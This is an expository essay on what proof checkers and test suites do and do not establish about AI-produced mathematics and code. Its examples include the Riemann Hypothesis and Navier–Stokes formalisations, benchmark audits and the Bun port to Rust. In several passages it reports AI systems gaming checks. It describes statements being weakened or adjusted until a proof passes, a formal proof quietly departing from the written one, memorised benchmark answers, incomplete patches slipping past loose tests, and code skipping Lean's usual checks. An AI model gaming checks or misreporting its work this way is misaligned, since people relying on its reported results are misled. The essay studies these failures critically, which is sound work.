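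A passing proof check can't rule out errors that make the formal statement weaker. If the list of finite simple groups includes an extra group, the statement is still true. If the definition of one family is so loose that every finite simple group belongs to it, the statement is trivial. If the definition of "simple group" is too narrow, the theorem leaves some groups out, and if nothing satisfies the definition, the theorem is vacuous. Anyone who checks the statement of the classification after the proof has passed should therefore look hardest for definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

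The difficulty of the proof is also evidence of whether the formal statement is right. Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, proved a formal version of Paul Erdős's open problem 124 on its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that this version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A very short proof of a famous open problem is more likely to mean that the formal statement is wrong than that everyone had missed an easy argument. A proof that has to use most of the known theory of finite groups is much better evidence that the statement is right, because a trivial statement wouldn't need that theory.

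An accepted proof is weakest as evidence that the formal statement is right when one system writes both and can change the statement until a proof goes through. The system would end up with an accepted proof whether or not the statement was right. Settling the statement before the proof search begins prevents this. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so the only evidence for its formal statement comes from people reading the code or trying to prove things about the definitions.

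### An audit of five benchmarks

Developers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks written in Lean: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in more than one edition, and the 13 editions in the audit contain 10,318 problems.

The researchers wrote checkers that run inside Lean. Some try to prove that a statement is broken, for instance by finding numbers that make it false or by deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses. Others look for risky patterns. When one of these finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and flags the division if the proof fails.

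The 4,833 findings include 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction in ℕ. Lean could certify that something was wrong in 398 of them. These totals are not error rates, because most findings are only warnings and the same problem can appear in several editions and be counted each time. On ProverBench, a language model that reread the warnings dismissed 35% of the findings without losing any confirmed error. Half of the certified findings (199) are axioms in the ProverBench files, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems, so at most about 2.5% of its problems have a certified fault.

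The real error rate could be higher, because these checkers can't detect a statement that is true and consistent but different from the original problem. To find such errors, the researchers used language models to compare the formal and informal versions. On 92 problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false.

Human auditors can also get this wrong. One of the audit's main examples of a missing condition is a linear algebra exercise about *finite-dimensional* vector spaces, whose formal version omits "finite-dimensional". The researchers say that the theorem needs this condition, but it holds for all vector spaces given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

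The errors can lower or raise benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable. Two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, the provers solved three and two respectively. Statements that are too weak raise scores. When the researchers replaced ProofNet with an edition that repairs such statements, the pass rates of the provers they tested fell. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are right.

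Proofs that pass the kernel can still prove the wrong statements. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked 635 published proofs from two AI provers. None contained a placeholder, and none used extra axioms beyond those that express trust in the compiler. But an automatic comparison with the informal problems flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items on the miniF2F test set as mismatched. This rate is a rough estimate because the comparison relies on a language model's measure of similarity. Experts in another study found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of it, but similar rates don't show that both studies identified the same items.

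### Twenty-six textbooks

In spring 2026 researchers at Meta reported that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked declarations in around 500,000 lines. The project's paper said that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction on the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy went through that book and couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry folder, and it appeared to him that the system had succeeded on every result already in Mathlib and failed on all the others.

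These comments cover two books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library, but they do show that the number of checked declarations is weak evidence of fidelity. The project also tried to check whether its translations were faithful and whether the system had cheated, but it left most of that work to other AI systems. In McCarthy's book at least, those systems seem to have missed errors that a Lean expert could see by reading.

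### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that it can. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify the result. The formal theorems cover two of the four alternatives in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem description, those in which a smooth solution breaks down in infinite space or in a repeating box.

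Other formal work on these equations concerns different theorems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced progress with Levent Alpöge a few hours before OpenAI, said that they too had Lean proofs. A separate project, *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, proves that solutions exist in a weaker sense, with a note in its description that it does not claim they are smooth beyond the stated properties. Without that note, a reader could easily take "existence for Navier–Stokes, checked in Lean" to refer to the prize problem.

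Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and found that they differ. Their first example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a solution φ to a differential equation with a given function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). The written proof bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because its bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

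The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation can multiply the size of a wave by about |k|, and each extra derivative of F that is controlled multiplies the bound on that size by 1/|k|. With four extra derivatives, the terms of the series shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires the terms to shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative.

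The second example comes from a proof that two solutions must be identical. The written version bounds an integral using only the size of the difference between the two velocities within a region. The Lean version also uses the gradient of that difference, and its proof avoids a theorem about integral transforms that the written proof cites from the literature. Neither bound follows directly from the other.

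None of this casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The formal proof uses the weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on the sharper one. Eigner and colleagues call a formalisation *statement-faithful* if it establishes the claim itself, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's argument. The examples show that OpenAI's formalisation isn't argument-faithful. This doesn't matter for the claim that a smooth fluid can break down, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the written proof is correct, because the kernel checked a different proof.

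A much simpler test by Bastounis and colleagues shows how a model can turn an incorrect written proof into a correct formal one. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. The model returned valid Lean code with the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². One would expect this if the model keeps revising until Lean accepts the result, since Lean doesn't compare the formal proof with the written one.

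OpenAI's only reported reply is a short confirmation of the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. The broadcaster says this mismatch makes the solution neither right nor wrong. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. If they want to understand why fluids break down, they need the written argument to be right, and the Lean code doesn't check it.

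### What the undecidability result proves

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to rule out faithful automatic translation. It generalises their example about x₁ + x₂ = n. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k, where k is at least 9, and defines n_e as the least n for which no natural numbers x₁, …, x_k make polynomial number e equal 0. It then uses n_e in a trivial identity, as before. On their definition, a faithful translator must translate the passage if n_e exists and refuse if it doesn't. A translator that is always faithful can therefore tell, for every e, whether n_e exists.

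No program can do that. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions, shows that any computer program can be turned into a polynomial equation of this kind with nine unknowns. The equation for a given n has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n, so n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. A perfect translator could therefore tell whether any given program stops on every input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem, which asks only whether a program stops on one given input, would fail to do this for some programs.

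A second theorem shows that adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" makes the question even harder, up through every finite level of a standard scale of difficulty. This theorem is the basis for the paper's informal claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", where "any" means any problem at a finite level of that scale.

The result depends heavily on the requirement that a translator must refuse when n_e doesn't exist. Without knowing whether n_e exists, a translator could write "There is a least n with this property, and the identity holds for it." This matches the textbook's claim, including its assumption that n_e exists. If there is no such n, the formal statement is false, and so is the textbook's. Whether n_e exists then has to be settled in the proof, and nobody expected a program to prove or refute everything. The theorem also does not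 rule out a translator that sometimes answers "undecided" and is right whenever it gives another answer.

The theorem is that no single procedure gives the right answer for every e. It also doesn't make any single translation impossible to check. For a particular e, n_e either exists or it doesn't, and someone may be able to find out which, as Bastounis and colleagues do in one line for x₁ + x₂ = n. Any given set of reliable axioms leaves some cases unsettled, since otherwise a program could settle every case by searching for proofs. But this gives no reason to think that people can't tell whether a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem requires the integers to be positive.

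Eigner and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to keep a human in the loop. It doesn't really support that, because we have no reason to think humans can answer the question for every e either. Their example of the ambiguous 0.37 is a better reason, since only the claim's author can resolve the ambiguity.

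## A complete audit: the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct, although nobody had read it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that checking a major proof usually takes months. The case is probably the clearest so far of an audit that ended with a mechanical check.

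Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis and four theorems that make the corresponding statement about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

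### The four criteria

The certificate is *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Its four criteria come from the questions Kevin Buzzard set out on Xena nine days earlier.

The first criterion is that the formal statement is correct. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis amounts to one line:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
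```

In words, if s is a zero of the zeta function and is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then its real part is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where Lean gives the function a default value.

The line states the Riemann Hypothesis only if `riemannZeta` is defined correctly. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe developing the theory of these functions in Mathlib and stating the hypothesis. They also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with a wrong definition. Their paper appeared in a journal in July 2025, and Alpöge dates the start of his work to 6 October 2026, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

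A reader who still distrusts the definition can look at a different theorem. Under Robin's inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't involve the zeta function. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to get a Lean proof of the inequality, and that this proof passed a full run of Comparator.

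The second criterion is that the code compiles, which is difficult at this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling Alpöge's library took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Dozens of people still reported compiling it and getting the same export file.

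The third is that the code proves the right statement. A library could give the name `RiemannHypothesis` to an easier statement, and a reader who saw only the name would miss it. Volunteers therefore wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Alpöge's five theorems also depend only on the three standard axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (related objects become equal when grouped into classes) and `Classical.choice` (one can pick a member from anything that isn't empty). The sample settings for Comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit these three axioms by name.

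The last criterion is that the proof is valid. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records a check on University of Waterloo servers. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files in a replay, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the five theorems depend. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran further checkers on the export. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche 3 minutes 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, reached a computation limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

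The certificate seems to have been issued slightly before the checks were finished. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel was still checking the full export the following morning. The main Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, was also still going. The kernel had already accepted every file in the replay, so the problem was more with the documentation than with the evidence. Still, both runs were unfinished when the communities declared "full confidence".

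### A second proof of the same theorems

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter proof. Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8% and the result never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across files, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed new arguments.

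There are two editions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Their five theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's.

| | Original | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 17,374,215 | About 76,000, without comments and blank lines |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Time to compile | 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine | 1–2 hours on 12 cores, with Mathlib already built |
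| Replay through Lean's kernel | All files accepted | All files accepted |
| Full Comparator run | Unfinished on 22 November | Accepted by six kernels after five hours |
| Axioms | The standard three | The standard three |

Rubinstein's Comparator result for the compact edition is from 26 November. His servers don't allow the sandbox that Comparator normally uses, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox. The compact edition is a complete proof of the same statement as the original, so the unfinished runs on the original are no longer needed to know whether the hypothesis is true.

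The rewrite also makes a hidden trick less plausible. Some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got through in a similar way. A trick of that kind would have had to get past every kernel, including two with correctness proofs, and then survive a rewrite that discarded more than 99% of the code. The rewrite would be stronger evidence if another company's model had done it.

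### What people contributed

The programs established that five formal statements follow from three axioms. It is a human judgement that these statements match what number theorists mean by them, and many people support that judgement for the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The joint certificate doesn't mention the other four theorems. Rubinstein's record explains why their statements match too, but fewer people support that judgement. These four theorems also cover only Dirichlet L-functions, whereas mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a statement about much wider families.

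People also had to run the checks and report them honestly. Rubinstein ran his with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the model that found the proof. If his had been the only report, readers would have been relying on the same model for both the proof and the audit. But he published his scripts and a dated log, and others got the same results on their own machines. For the reports to be false now, dozens of people would have to be wrong or dishonest in the same way, and anyone with a large enough computer could expose the error.

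Alpöge's note also explains how the argument works, and no program has checked that explanation. According to the note, the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and replaces a step that fails for whole numbers with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. In a footnote, Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. He relies on the Lean code to settle any doubt, but as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the code doesn't verify the written explanation.

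He also expects the method to extend further. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to functions attached to certain other number systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, it compiles but rests on three additional axioms that stand for published theorems. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it cites, so the kernel's check doesn't yet complete this audit.

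### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that formal proofs could make software trustworthy. Their paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, says that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, referees have gone through it, teachers have simplified it and other people have used the result in their own work, not because a formal derivation exists. This process also exposes mistakes. According to the paper, a formal proof about a program is so long and tedious that nobody will read it, so the process never starts and people never come to believe the proof.

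Seventeen million lines with almost no comments fit that description, yet mathematicians believed the result within days. Sutherland put the chance that anything was wrong at approximately zero.

The obvious reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is that people read proofs partly to find mistakes, and a kernel does this better than a referee because it checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the objection that one computer is then checking another's work. It argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, and that a kernel follows fixed rules while an AI model is statistical. The Collatz affair weakens the argument about bugs but not the one about fixed rules.

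The reply doesn't remove the social process. People have read Mathlib's definitions, built other theorems on them and corrected them for years. They have also tried to break the kernels, and have published and fixed the bugs they found. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that belief in a theorem depends on this kind of work, but people can do it on the statement and the checker, which are small and reused by everyone, without reading the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually favourable case for this. Its statement takes one line and was in the library before the proof existed, and it is famous enough that dozens of volunteers put aside other work to check it.

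In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a different possible proof, which is 940 pages long and, by his own account, has problems and is far from ready. Without a formal version, specialists can only find out whether it works the older way, by reading it.

### Knowing that and understanding why

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue more convincingly that a community gets other benefits from reading proofs. For example, if two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the remaining squares can't be covered with dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program could establish this by trying every arrangement, but a short argument also proves it. The two missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. This argument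 shows why no arrangement works, which the search does not, and it applies immediately to larger boards.

Mathematicians have the first kind of knowledge about the Riemann Hypothesis and very little of the second. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and that he said no human yet fully understands the proof.

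How much this matters depends on how someone wants to use the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. An author who assumed exactly what the Lean code proves can now drop the assumption without knowing anything about theta lifts, but someone who hopes to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand the argument.

People are trying to write that argument down. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said this had been a joke and apologised. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, a bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, so a reader still has to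 go to the Lean code for them. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, were also written largely by AI systems, and by 1 December Root.cz knew of no complete independent review of either by a person.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, designed its rules for the older process. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. By 2 December no journal had published a full account, so under these rules the institute can't award the prize before December 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not yet decided what to do.

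## What passing tests show about a program, and what a program proof adds

Few claims suit a proof assistant as well as the Riemann Hypothesis does. An AI system that writes software usually hands over a program and reports that the tests passed. In the billing example, it claims that its patch repairs the fault and that the patched program passes all 212 tests. Anyone can settle the second claim by rerunning the tests, but how much a pass shows about the repair depends on what the tests check.

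### What a test run establishes

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expected. For the billing program, a test might merge a list of two payments with a list of three and compare the result with a particular list of five. If it passes, the reader knows that this version of the program gave the expected output on this input and in this environment. The environment includes the operating system, the clock and the compiler settings. The test's author may have expected the wrong output, in which case a pass means the program is wrong on that input.

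Conclusions about untested inputs need a statistical argument. Suppose the program fails on 1% of the inputs it receives in use, and each test input is drawn at random from those inputs. The program would pass 100 tests with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and all 212 tests with probability of about 12%.

A program that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^n chance of passing n tests in a row. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so a tester needs 299 passing tests and no failures to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence. For a small failure rate p, the number is about 3/p, so ruling out one failure in a million takes about three million passing tests. Even that rate could matter to a company that handles ten million payments a day, because it would mean ten errors a day.

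The probability that the program is good also depends on where the program came from, so it isn't the 95%. If nine in ten programs from some source fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail, about 31% of the programs that pass all 299 tests are faulty.

Programmers usually choose test inputs rather than drawing them at random from real use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of hand-written tests that pass. A well-chosen test can be far more effective than a random one. If the program loses a payment only when two payments arrive in the same second, it might take millions of random tests to find the fault, while a programmer who suspects it can write one test that finds it every time. But if all 212 tests use payments from different seconds, 10,000 more of the same kind won't find it.

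### Tests that are too strict or too loose

A test can be too loose, so that a wrong program passes, or too strict, so that a correct program fails. Loose tests are the greater danger to someone who relies on the program, because only they lead to false acceptances. Strict tests mainly distort what people believe about AI systems' coding ability, which developers measure by the share of tested problems a model solves.

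SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard benchmark of this kind, has 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and doesn't break anything that worked before.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

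In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the solution that a programmer could reasonably have done differently. One problem requires a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covers one bug in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

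OpenAI's summary attributes all 82 cases to tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed count also includes faulty problem descriptions. The distinction matters little here because the fault is usually a mismatch between the test and the description. For example, the test for `get_annotation` would be fair if the description gave the function's name.

OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. The 16.4% is already well above the 5% to 10% that the research institute Epoch AI estimated for the benchmark.

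When a test is too strict, passing it can also be partly evidence of what a model read in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

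OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After a review by AI agents, a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1% of the 731). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

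This audit also looked for loose tests. The engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents did so in 4.1%, so the agents may be missing many of the faults that lead to false acceptances. The scores also suggest that false acceptances occur. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the models must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, they passed at least 105. Some of these passes may be correct solutions that happened to match a strict test, but others are probably incomplete solutions.

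### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The *maintainers* of a software project decide which patches to merge into the official code, and they look for more than tests can check. In its *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR describes its first comparison between passing tests and being ready to merge, which used 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Reviewers examined 15 patches by AI agents and considered none of them ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a patch, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests.

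METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the newer and larger comparison. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

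After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests failed to detect. Maintainers rejected others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections count against the tests only if passing is taken to show that the project can use the patch, not just that the patch works.

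Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, probably because OpenAI examined problems that models kept failing, where overly strict tests would be more common.

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The agents had only one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. The baseline was only 68% because the experts rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, so expert review is not reliable enough to treat as the truth.

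### A port with an old program to compare against

Tests are much stronger evidence when a trusted program already does the job and the new one only has to behave the same way. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes such reimplementations among the projects where agents can complete work that would take a human expert days or weeks, because progress is easy to verify.

A large example is the port of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and was written mostly in the programming language Zig until 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once and separate copies reviewing the others' code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an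 interest in the story.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once it passed the suite on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion always runs the code inside it. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which disappears from release builds, the ones users receive, along with everything inside it. One of these assertions contained the call that added a file to a list of files to reload. The file was missing from the list only in release builds, so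 a test run on a debug build couldn't have found the bug.

Another regression appeared only with large inputs. A placeholder value reduced the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.

The port also exposed a test that was too strict. The test gave the program a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error, because the Zig version would run out of space. The Rust version used less space, so it read the whole file correctly and failed the test.

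Nineteen regressions is very few for a program of this size, though users may find more. The tests seem to have been good evidence that the new Bun behaves like the old one. They were weaker evidence that either version is correct, because the last Zig release had presumably passed its tests too, yet Sumner lists 128 bugs in it that the Rust version fixes. Anthropic was confident enough to build Claude Code on the Rust version from June. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic shipped it.

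### Preconditions, postconditions and sorting

Tests can't feasibly cover every input of an ordinary program, but a proof can cover them all at once. A program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years.

The specification for such a proof usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true of the input before the program starts, and the *postcondition* is what must be true of the output when it finishes. The proof shows that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition. For the billing program's merge algorithm, the precondition is that both lists are in date order, and the postcondition is that the output is in date order and contains every payment from both lists exactly once.

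The algorithm repeatedly compares the first payments left in the two lists and moves the earlier one to the end of the output. A proof of its correctness uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Here the invariant is that the output is in date order, that it contains exactly the payments removed from the lists, and that none of them is later than any payment still in the lists. Each step preserves the invariant because it moves the earliest remaining payment. Each step also shortens a list, so the algorithm eventually stops. Once both lists are empty, the invariant implies the postcondition, however long the lists were.

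If real data breaks the precondition, the proof doesn't apply. For example, if one list comes from an office in another time zone and is slightly out of order, the merged list may be out of order too, even though the proof is valid.

The postcondition is also easy to get wrong. If it requires only that the output is in order, an empty list satisfies it, as with the merge algorithm earlier, and some obvious repairs don't work either. Suppose a program has to sort the list 3, 1, 3:

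| Postcondition | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| It is in order, contains the same numbers ignoring repeats, and is as long as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each number as often as the input does | None |

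A billing program that met the fourth specification could delete one customer's payment and duplicate another's, even though the specification looks convincing. A proof assistant would accept a correct proof for any of the five specifications, but every wrong output in the table would fail a single test that expects 1, 3, 3. Running a few ordinary tests on a program that already has a proof is therefore an easy way to find out whether the specification is too loose.

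Even the specification in the last row may be too weak for payments. It allows two payments with the same date to appear in either order, which matters if the company charges a fee whenever a balance drops below zero. Someone who knows the business has to decide whether the order is part of the claim.

### The verified compression library

The lean-zip library, which a Claude agent searched for faults in more than 105 million test runs, is a good example of what a program proof covers. According to the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison built it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. Lean (2026) makes a stronger claim on its website, that a general-purpose AI autonomously converted the C library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite and proved the code correct.

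With shorter names, the main theorem is:

```
data.size ≤ limit → decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data
```

The precondition, before the arrow, is that the data is no larger than a limit the caller chooses. The postcondition is that compressing the data at any level and then decompressing it succeeds and returns exactly the original. This is what most people want from a compression program, and no test suite could establish it for every file.

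Taken alone, though, the theorem would also be true of a program that never made a file smaller and just returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing. It also doesn't establish that other programs can read the compressed files. Evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as the tests. Nor does the theorem cover decompressing files that lean-zip didn't produce.

The agent found two faults outside the proved code. One was a denial of service in the unverified code that reads an archive's structure, where a badly formed archive could make the program run out of memory. The other was an overflow in Lean's runtime. When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the result could exceed the largest number it could hold, leaving too little room for the data that followed. Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in a release of 14 April, and the runtime now stops with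 an error instead.

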